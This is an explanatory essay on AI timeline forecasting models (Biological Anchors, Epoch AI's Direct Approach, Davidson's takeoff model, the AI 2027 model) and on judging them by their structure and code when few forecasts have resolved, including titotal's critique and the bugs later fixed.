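# Judging AI timeline models by their structure when few of their forecasts have come due

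## The models, and why their forecasts can rarely be scored

An AI timeline model is a set of equations and estimates that produces a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for a milestone in artificial intelligence. The milestone is usually some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers at nonprofits, funders and think tanks build these models from a few measurable trends: how much companies spend on chips, how fast chips and algorithms improve, and how well AI systems do on tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, write that the best-known models now shape expectations in research, industry and government. Hardly any of the main forecasts can be checked against an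 outcome yet, so anyone deciding how far to trust a model has to look at how it works.

### Compute anchors

The oldest approach estimates how many operations per second the human brain performs and projects when computers will match it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 and arrived at 2010, then used it again in 1999 and arrived at 2040.

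The best-known modern version is Biological Anchors, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would rival the Industrial Revolution's. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Since nobody knows the answer, Cotra weighted six compute anchors (estimates of the computation needed for human-level AI, each based on a reference point such as the brain). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, summarised them as follows.

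| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network with the brain's processing power, if up to 1,000 seconds of experience show whether a change to it helped | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
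| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The anchors depend on judgement even where the biology seems well established. Simple arithmetic on the brain gives about 10²⁷ FLOP for the lifetime anchor, but Cotra raised it because human designs rarely match nature's efficiency, and because such a low figure would imply a good chance that a program on the scale of AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft, was already transformative.

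Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training run. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

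### Trends and scaling laws

Other forecasters extrapolate a measured trend rather than reasoning from the brain. The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR defines an AI's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, perhaps faster towards the end, and was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

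To get a date from this, someone must choose the horizon at which the milestone arrives, and the AI Futures Project calls that choice a guess. If the milestone needs a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, getting there from five hours takes five doublings, or three years at the seven-month pace. A working year of 2,000 hours takes closer to nine doublings, or five years.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model from 2023, gets its threshold from a scaling law, a regular relationship between the size of a training run and how well the resulting model predicts text. The law it uses is:

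L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here L is the model's prediction error, E is the error no model can get below, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training data. As N and D grow, L falls towards E and the model's writing gets harder to tell from a person's, so a judge has to read more of it to spot the difference.

Epoch AI set the milestone at roughly the point where a judge would need a whole scientific paper to tell the model's text from a human's, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). Human judges need more text than an ideal statistician, by a median factor of 53 taken from an internal poll, which lowers the required computation. Solving the law for computation then gives the threshold. Epoch AI treats this as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to reach good reasoning that take less computation than imitating human text,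 and shifts its estimates downward to allow for that. The resulting median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

### One division

Most of these models have the same skeleton:

years to milestone = (orders of magnitude from today's level to the milestone threshold) ÷ (orders of magnitude gained per year)

For models built on computation, the level is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gives the example on its website that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. In the Direct Approach, the milestone arrives in the first year when algorithmic efficiency × dollars spent × FLOP per dollar exceeds the threshold. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when counted in orders of magnitude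 (factors of ten).

Cotra's rates are about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year from algorithms, 0.12 from cheaper computation and 0.15 from spending, or 0.39 in all. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is ten orders of magnitude higher, and dividing ten by 0.39 gives 26 years, or 2048, very close to her published median. The same calculation gives 2031 for the lifetime anchor. For the evolution anchor it gives 2064, or later once her ceilings on spending and progress take effect.

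The growth rate matters as much as the size of the gap. At one order of magnitude a year, the ten-order gap closes in ten years instead of 26. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that growth has been faster than Cotra projected.

### Takeoff models

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and if they do more of it, the growth rate should rise. The discussion so far has left out this effect by treating the growth rate as set by outside factors. A takeoff model is a model of how fast AI improves once AI itself speeds up AI research.

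In a toy case, four orders of magnitude at a steady one per year take four years. If each order of magnitude gained doubles the speed of the next, they take 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ years, a little under two. In general, when the rate changes, the total time is the sum of many small steps, each divided by the rate at that point.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He first estimated the gap between the two in effective compute, which the blog Astral Codex Ten reports as one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely about four. He then estimated how quickly AI would cross that gap by simulating an economy in which investment rises and AI takes over a growing share of research on software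 and chips.

One of his rough calculations illustrates why the feedback could be strong. He assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He also assumes that ideas will be a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI exists, so a doubling will take four million researcher-years. The computers that trained the first AGI could, on his assumptions, run 100 million copies of it as researchers. He estimates that the first doubling would take about a month, though dividing four million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks.

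He added a bottleneck parameter to counter this, because some work has to wait for chips, experiments or people. With everything included, he got AGI around 2043 and about three years between the 20% and 100% marks. The full model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty minor ones.

The AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, combines the families. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to a guessed threshold for the Automated Coder, the point when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Coding automation speeds up research along the way. After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, up to the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers working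 without AI.

### Where the forecasts stand

The newest of the main forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), dates from 10 November 2026. All of its authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They revised their forecasts mostly because of a METR estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

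| Forecast | Milestone | Made in | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Transformative AI | 2020 | 2050 |
| Davidson's takeoff model | AGI | 2023 | 2043 |
| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | 2023, revised to January 2024 | 2029 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2023 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | AGI by the site's own criteria | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
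| Lifland's overall view | Automated Coder | December 2025 | Mid-2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 |

Some of the spread in the forecasts comes from the age of the models' data. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with recent data on computation and algorithms.

### Why nobody can score them yet

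Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against thousands of outcomes. If it rains on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain, they are well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts (forecasts whose outcome is known) first among the reasons why AGI forecasts can't be checked this way. AGI is a one-time event that hasn't happened yet.

When a forecast does come due, that one outcome will be limited evidence about the models, and it won't show whether their equations were right. The Direct Approach gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and Biological Anchors gives about 8%. An arrival by then would favour the Direct Approach by roughly seven to one, while no arrival would favour Biological Anchors by only about two to one.

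People would also argue over whether the milestone had been reached. The two survey answers in the table are 69 years apart, though both came from a single survey of the field. That gap has at least as much to do with wording as with beliefs about technology. Sarma and colleagues add that capability, deployment and economic effect can come years apart, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Davidson concedes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that the quantities he uses to track capability are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today".

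A forecaster's record on smaller questions may not show how well they can forecast AGI. Metaculus users as a group are well calibrated on the questions that have resolved. But whether an AI will pass 90% on a named test by next year is a precise question with a near deadline, unlike the question of when AGI will arrive. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and subject experts still disagreed widely about AI after months of structured argument, so at least one group was badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise deserves more weight.

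The one sizeable set of old predictions is in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 statements that gave a timeline to a single year. Fifteen had already failed. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failed predictions, and Sarma and colleagues repeat that conclusion in 2026.

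The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace noted in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The authors had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, including whether it rested on expert authority. Several people, including Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had ended up on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, 54% of predictions from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% from other AI researchers, 47% from futurists and 13% from everyone else. However, he called the data incredibly sparse.

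In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that the broader pessimism about AI forecasts is still justified. He pointed out that experts still disagree by decades, many dated predictions have failed, and AI forecasters lack the quick feedback that psychologists find helps expertise develop. The last point seems the strongest, and it applies to modellers too, since Cotra never got to learn whether an earlier choice of anchor was good. The fifteen failed predictions are weaker evidence here because many of the predictions in the database were little more than hunches. Armstrong and Sotala thought experts would do better if they broke the problem into parts and built models.

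A sensible-looking date is also weak evidence that a model is sound. Astral Codex Ten raises the worry that a forecaster with dozens of uncertain numbers will revise them whenever the answer looks absurd and stop once it matches the prevailing mood. This can happen without any dishonesty, and it makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it appears.

### Four places to go wrong

We can still examine the models themselves. Structural validity is how well a model's equations and causal assumptions match the system it describes, whether or not its outputs have been accurate. A model can forecast accurately from wrong assumptions. For example, a gap of ten orders of magnitude closing at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year takes as long to close as a gap of twenty closing at 0.78, so a modeller could double both the gap and the rate by mistake and still get the year right.

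Errors can come from a model's inputs or its parameters. Inputs are quantities fed in from outside, such as yearly growth in spending on chips or the falling price of computation. Parameters are numbers inside the equations that someone has to estimate, such as Epoch AI's factor of 53 for slow human judges or Davidson's bottleneck term. Many parameters are guesses, and the AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its own.

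The models' equations may have the wrong form. All the compute-based models rank AI systems on a single scale, where more effective compute means more ability. The Direct Approach has no term for AI speeding up AI research, as Epoch AI points out when comparing it with Davidson's model. Armstrong and Sotala object more basically that such forecasts hold only if reaching AI takes steady work and no new insight, and that forecasters often don't argue for this assumption.

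Finally, there is the milestone threshold, the level of the measured quantity at which a model counts the milestone as reached, such as 10²⁸ or 10⁴¹ FLOP, or a month-long or year-long task. Errors in the threshold take the longest to detect. A wrong figure for spending growth shows up in the next year's company accounts, but a threshold set too low can go unnoticed until AI passes it without reaching the milestone.

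## Testing the equations and the code directly

A reader can find some of these errors before any forecast comes due by comparing a model's equations with existing knowledge and its code with its written description. The fullest set of such tests comes from system dynamics, a way of simulating companies, cities or economies as quantities that build up, drain away and affect one another through feedback. Jay Forrester, who founded the field, and his colleague Peter Senge published a list of 17 tests in 1980. The list covers a model's structure, its behaviour and the policy conclusions people draw from it, according to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* (Zagonel and Corbet, 2006).

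### Checking the structure

Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, recommends testing a model's equations one at a time before comparing its output with past data. A system dynamics model is a theory about causes, so showing that one equation conflicts with a known causal relationship refutes the model, even if its output matches the record. A modeller whose equations fail should change them rather than adjust a parameter until the problem disappears. Barlas (1989), in *Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws*, acknowledges that these tests are informal and qualitative, which makes their results hard to communicate. This drawback is worse in AI forecasting, where people know less about the causes and have more room to dispute whether an equation conflicts with them.

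The AI 2027 timelines model is a good test case because its code is public and outsiders have examined it closely. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 alongside the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons up to a threshold. Just under half of the probability went to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

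*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by the blogger titotal, examines the reasons given for expecting doublings to get easier at a steady rate. One was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. But if older models went unreleased for longer, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and recent progress has been slower than it looks. Eli Lifland, one of the timeline model's two main forecasters, agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. That would fit the curve, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is roughly a half. titotal doubted the claim, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

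The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) offers better arguments for the general shape. It argues, for instance, that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over between tasks more than specialised knowledge does. It also describes a small structural test in which Lifland estimated how hard various doublings are relative to one another, without looking at what his answers implied for the equation. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and about 30% when he compared one to four weeks with one to four years.

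No fixed percentage can match both answers. Lifland concluded that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other functions, found none that was as simple and fitted his intuitions better, and kept the original. The choice is defensible, since the test rests on one programmer's intuitions, but it means that the equation was kept for convenience and the 10% isn't a measured value.

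Another check is dimensional consistency, which means both sides of an equation should have the same units without relying on scaling constants that have no real-world meaning. Timeline models rarely have mismatched units, but they can treat two quantities that share a unit as the same when they mean different things. The AI Futures Project found two such errors in its own work. In one, the model set AI's current boost to research speed at 1.1, meaning 10% faster than with no AI help. The code then applied that boost to progress counted in months at the 2024 pace, which AI help had already raised by 3% to 8%. The boost relative to 2024 should have been roughly 2% to 7%.

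The other case is the time horizon, which the more complex version of the model defines as the time a top expert would need. METR instead times skilled people who may not know the task well. The AI Futures Project guesses that the same AI would score perhaps five times higher on METR's measure. Both measures are in hours, so checking the units alone would not reveal the difference.

A model's parameters have to be consistent with one another as well as individually plausible. One step in the complex version relied on a guess that time horizons would be doubling every three months at that point. But the same model already had them doubling that fast about eight doublings earlier, when the horizon was 2.5 hours. On the superexponential curve, the doubling time would have fallen to little more than a month by the later step. The AI Futures Project replied that the inconsistency "might be true"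 and removed the separate estimate from its next model.

A model's boundary is adequate if the model leaves out nothing that matters for what it is used to study. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) gives the example of a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab with no internal currents. She points out that we can rule out this model for studying how ocean currents will change without running it. Epoch AI's Direct Approach has no term for AI-driven research, so it can't be used to study how fast a takeoff would go, though it might still give a reasonable date for the arrival of transformative AI.

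titotal lists what the AI 2027 model leaves out, including regulation, economic growth, the supply of training data and the distribution of talented people among companies. Lifland's own forecast gives a rough idea of how much he thought such omissions mattered. With his parameters, the two versions of the model gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his overall median was 2030, mostly because he expected the missing factors to cause more delay than acceleration.

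These checks take little effort. Zagonel and Corbet cite a 2005 comparison in which Wakeland and Hoarfrost found that checks of structure, units and boundaries gave more benefit for the effort than sensitivity analysis, which is more popular. Wakeland and Hoarfrost acknowledged that their scoring was partly subjective. The checks also don't replace one another. Sterman (1983) writes in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* that no responsible modeller would be satisfied with a single test.

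### The 45-month limit

People often can't say how a system should behave in ordinary conditions, but they usually know what should happen at the extremes. For example, a factory with no workers should produce nothing. Forrester and Senge's extreme-conditions test uses this knowledge. The modeler puts a very large or very small value into an equation and checks whether the answer still makes sense.

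The superexponential curve is easy to test this way. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.5 × 0.9 = 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.6 months, and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Starting in April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in about January 2029. Rearranging the sum gives the horizon H at any month t, where H₀ is the starting horizon:

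H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 45 months the term in brackets is negative, so the formula stops producing real numbers. When titotal used it to calculate the 80% time horizon in 2030, the result was −2542 − 11372i.

As titotal accepts, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while, and the simulation stops once the horizon reaches the threshold. The more serious problem is that H₀ doesn't appear in the limit. The AI 2027 model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, but the horizon would become infinite in the same month from any other starting value. The table shows how this affects the forecast for the two forecasters' thresholds of 1.5 months (250 working hours) and ten years (20,000 hours). It leaves out the speedup from AI doing research and the months the model adds for making the AI cheap and fast.

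| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 46 | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52 | 234 | 44.8 |

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the milestone by more than 13 years on a steady exponential, but on the superexponential curve the delay is 15 months with the lower threshold and eight months with the higher one.

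A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had already tried this on the full simulation. With a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The most likely date and the median are probably so far apart because the simulation mixes several growth curves. Runs with steady exponential growth arrive decades from now and make the median later, while the superexponential runs cluster at early dates. Many superexponential runs arrive well before 45 months because the simulation draws the first doubling time at random, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, and then adds the speedup from AI research.

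The AI Futures Project answered that mambo-12345 and titotal had lowered the starting time horizon without also lengthening the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, then an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. They should have shifted the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project also noted that a horizon of a millisecond may not mean anything, which might excuse odd behaviour there.

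With the correction, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, each 10% shorter than the one before. The first would take 4.5 ÷ 0.9³⁶ months, or roughly 16 years, and all of them together would take about 160 years. This removes the absurd result, and the reply is right about what a superexponential trend implies.

The test was still worth running, though. The published equations contained no link between the horizon and the doubling time, so a user could change either one alone. And even with the correct starting horizon, the forecast depends mostly on two numbers, the first doubling time and the 10%. Raising the threshold 80-fold, from six weeks to ten years, moves the date by less than eight months. If the first doubling takes nine months instead of 4.5, the limit moves from 45 months to 90. Someone looking at the chart of measured time horizons could easily suppose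 that the forecast depends mostly on the measurements.

The AI Futures Project kept the curve in its next model, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling, and said it should originally have given superexponential growth more weight. In the new model, each doubling requires an amount of effective compute instead of a number of months. The curve still has a limit, which AI reaches after 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the first doubling requires. The date when AI reaches it now depends on how fast effective compute grows.

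### The code and the write-up

A computer model's written description can differ from its code. The more complex version of the AI 2027 model, "benchmarks and gaps", was the one its authors preferred. It first estimates when AI will match the best human score, about 1.5, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. The write-up described fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, to AI systems' past scores.

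titotal read the code and found nothing in it that used RE-Bench data. The simulation took the date from a variable that each forecaster had filled in by hand. The logistic curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland had entered September 2025 to January 2031, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic had entered August 2025 to November 2026. Anyone could have deleted the curve without changing a single result.

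titotal first said that the write-up had left this variable out, and called that a falsehood. The claim was wrong, because a table in the RE-Bench section listed the forecasters' dates. titotal added a correction and an apology, but still held that a reader would have thought the curve's output went into the simulation.

The AI Futures Project disagreed. It said that the text just under the forecasts gave reasons for departing from the curve, and that two forecasters couldn't have had different dates if both had used the curve directly. It accepted that the write-up wasn't fully clear and added a sentence saying the dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the logistic forecast. It also basically agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step had no point, blamed time pressure, and dropped the step from its next model.

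The table shows that the authors hid nothing. But the step was meant to tie the model to measured data, and in practice that link was whatever weight two people gave to a curve while choosing dates.

The curve also had a weakness that shows up when its ceiling is set to an extreme value. Past scores give very little information about where an S-curve will level off until it starts to do so, so the authors had to choose the ceiling. They chose 2.0 and reported that changing it made little difference, but they had tried a range of 1.75 to 2.25, in which a change of 0.25 moves the date by around half a year. titotal pointed out that the whole range lies above the best human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The authors have since added the words "within this range" to their claim that the ceiling makes little difference.

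The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The biggest that titotal found was a bug in the equation for AI's effect on research speed, which titotal discovered by running the equation into the past. Fixing that bug alone made the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later. Fixing everything the two critics raised, along with a few smaller problems the project found itself, moved the simpler version's median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes came entirely from a more careful reading of about 300 lines of code, not from new developments in AI.

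### Reproducing a published result

The best-known code check of a forecasting model was in epidemiology. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published projections from a simulation now known as CovidSim, including about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the coronavirus. The projections influenced the British lockdown. When the team released the code that spring, software engineers criticized its quality, and some said nobody should trust its output. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran it under CODECHECK, a scheme in which an outsider reruns the code behind published research and certifies the output. Most of his numbers were within 5% of the published ones, and the patterns were the same.

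Eglen's check showed that the published figures came from that code with those inputs, so nobody had mistyped them, edited them by hand or relied on a quirk of one computer. Eglen didn't set out to judge whether the team had the right infection rate or whether people would behave as the simulation assumed. An epidemic model can pass this kind of check and still be wrong by a factor of ten if assumptions like these are wrong.

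Trying to reproduce the AI 2027 model's results would have exposed one fault but missed the larger ones. The *AI 2027* website carried a graph of rising time horizons that many readers took for the model's forecast, but anyone who tried to regenerate it from the model would have failed. titotal found no trace of the graph in the simulation code, and Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough idea. The AI Futures Project later found a bug in the separate code that had drawn it. The project had meant each doubling of the time horizon to be 15% easier than the last, but the code made each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm* 15% easier. The resulting curve was too high in 2025, though it ended up in a similar place at the start of 2027.

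Rerunning the simulation would not have exposed the research-speed bug. Someone who reran the faulty code would have got a median of about August 2027 every time and concluded that the result was correct. A rerun would also have reproduced the RE-Bench dates exactly. To find these problems, someone had to compare the code with what the authors meant it to do.

### Adequate for what?

A model can be wrong even if its code matches its description perfectly. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, if verifying means showing that it is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every part is known to be correct. Anyone can prove the sum that gives 45 months, but not the claim that each doubling takes 10% less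 time than the last, because that depends on facts about AI that nobody has fully measured. The model's inputs can't be proved either. Even a time horizon depends on whom METR hired to do the tasks and how well they knew the work.

Two of the paper's points apply especially to timeline models. When a prediction fails, the modeller often can't tell whether the main idea was wrong or one of the many assumptions around it. And when two errors cancel out, as a doubled gap and a doubled growth rate would, there is often no way to notice. Oreskes and colleagues still call it critical, when writing code, to compare a simulation with an exact mathematical solution where one exists. For the AI 2027 model, that would mean switching off the research speedup and checking that the simulation gives the same date as the geometric series. The researchers want people to call this benchmarking, since agreement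 between two pieces of mathematics is no evidence about the world.

A structural test can therefore count heavily against a model but can never establish it. Parker thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether a model is true, because modellers simplify on purpose and usually know from the start that it isn't. She would ask whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, user, method and set of circumstances. She distinguishes a model that succeeds on one occasion from a model that would very likely succeed whenever people used it that way. Forecasters can check whether a storm-surge model is reliable in this second sense by trying it on many storms. AGI will arrive at most once, so for a timeline model they can only look for indirect evidence, including how the model is built.

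Her approach also gives modellers a way to lower their sights. If nobody can tell whether a climate model is accurate enough to predict, people can ask whether it is good enough to show what might happen, which is easier. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for its own model when it says it wanted readers to see why 2027 was a plausible year. (Whether a flawed model is better than none is a separate argument.)

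I doubt the original version was adequate even for that.

The superexponential curve gives an early date from almost any starting point, so an early date shows only that someone found 4.5 months and 10% plausible. Readers could judge those two numbers directly, without a simulation.

Parker's emphasis on the user favours the successor, however. She describes a study of flood policy in the Rhine delta whose modellers judged their simulation on its accuracy, its speed, and whether local officials and residents could understand it and try out options. The AI Futures Project built its next model with a web app in which anyone can change the parameters and see how the trajectory changes. The app doesn't make the equations any truer, but it lets a reader find out in a few minutes what a 2027 forecast depends on, without reading the code.

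## The link between the measured trend and the predicted milestone

A model with sound equations and clean code still needs someone to decide what level of the trend counts as the milestone. Biological Anchors states this threshold in FLOP, the Direct Approach in the amount of text a judge must read, and the AI 2027 model in hours of skilled human work. Davidson's takeoff model needs two thresholds, one for AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and one for 100%.

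Fitting a model to past data can't show whether its threshold is right. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon H has risen in a straight line:

log H(t) = a + b·t

The forecast date is when the trend line reaches the threshold H*. Measurements of past AI systems determine a and b in the line's equation, but H* doesn't appear in it, so every threshold above today's horizon fits the measurements equally well. Two forecasters can agree about every measurement and still choose very different thresholds. The measurements are evidence against a threshold only once AI has passed it and the milestone hasn't arrived.

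### Brain-based anchors

Each of Cotra's compute anchors combines an estimate of how many operations a brain (or evolution) performed with an assumption that training a transformative AI takes a related number. Neuroscientists can improve the estimate, but nobody can check the assumption directly because nobody has trained a transformative AI. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), the paper behind the Direct Approach, adds that timeline models of this kind usually forecast only human-level AI, with no earlier milestones to test them on.

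The lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, can arguably be checked already, though. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, starting from roughly 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Five years at that pace gives a little over 10²⁸ FLOP, which is the level of the lifetime anchor. If that anchor were right, companies could have trained a transformative AI by about 2025, and they didn't. Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight, so dropping it changes her forecast little. She had also raised the figure above what simple arithmetic on the brain gives, and a defender of the anchor could raise it again. If growth continues at the same pace, the short-horizon anchor of 10³² FLOP can be checked the same way in about 2029.

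Cotra and METR use "horizon" to mean different things. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to show whether a change to the network helped, which affects how much computation training takes. METR's is the length of a task the finished AI can do. Astral Codex Ten treats the two as one when it argues that time horizons have already narrowed the choice among Cotra's anchors. It argues that AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds without having transformed the economy, which would rule out the short-horizon anchor. The long-horizon anchor looks unlikely too, it argues, because people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year. But an AI might learn to do month-long tasks from feedback that arrives within minutes, so evidence about METR's horizon doesn't settle Cotra's.

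Astral Codex Ten also notes that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so someone who kept only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would get almost the same date. That makes the forecast less sensitive to the weights, but it isn't evidence that the middle of the range is correct.

### From prediction error to human-like text

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a threshold that came from something researchers can measure. They started with a language model's prediction error, or loss, which is its average surprise at each token of human text. Information theory splits this into two parts:

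loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of human text, the surprise that even a perfect predictor would have because human writing isn't fully predictable. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by the difference between the model's predictions q and the true distribution p. If E, the floor in the scaling law, equals H(p), then the loss above the floor is D, and the scaling law gives D for a training run of any size.

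Under the scaling law, a model would need infinite computation to reach D = 0, where it copies people perfectly, so a forecaster has to choose a value of D above zero as the milestone. Barnett and Besiroglu did this by imagining a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to work out whether a person or the model wrote it.

The judge starts at even odds. Each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by D on average. A judge who wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is 2.2, so an ideal judge needs about 2.2 ÷ D tokens. People miss most of the clues and need S times as many:

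k ≈ 2.2 × S ÷ D

Barnett and Besiroglu call k the model's "k-performance". Halving D doubles k. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay on the method, derives this relationship by treating the Turing test as a statistical test between two hypotheses. In a chess version of the test, if a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program would have to be about as good as a grandmaster, since nearly all games end sooner.

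Epoch AI based its estimate for transformative AI on the length of the average scientific paper, a k of about 5,600 tokens. At Epoch AI's median S of 53, D has to fall to about 0.021 to reach that k. Under the scaling law with Epoch AI's central values, this takes about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Each doubling of k multiplies the computation required by about 90, so Epoch AI's 80% range for k, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, covers about 13 orders of magnitude of computation. That is as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors.

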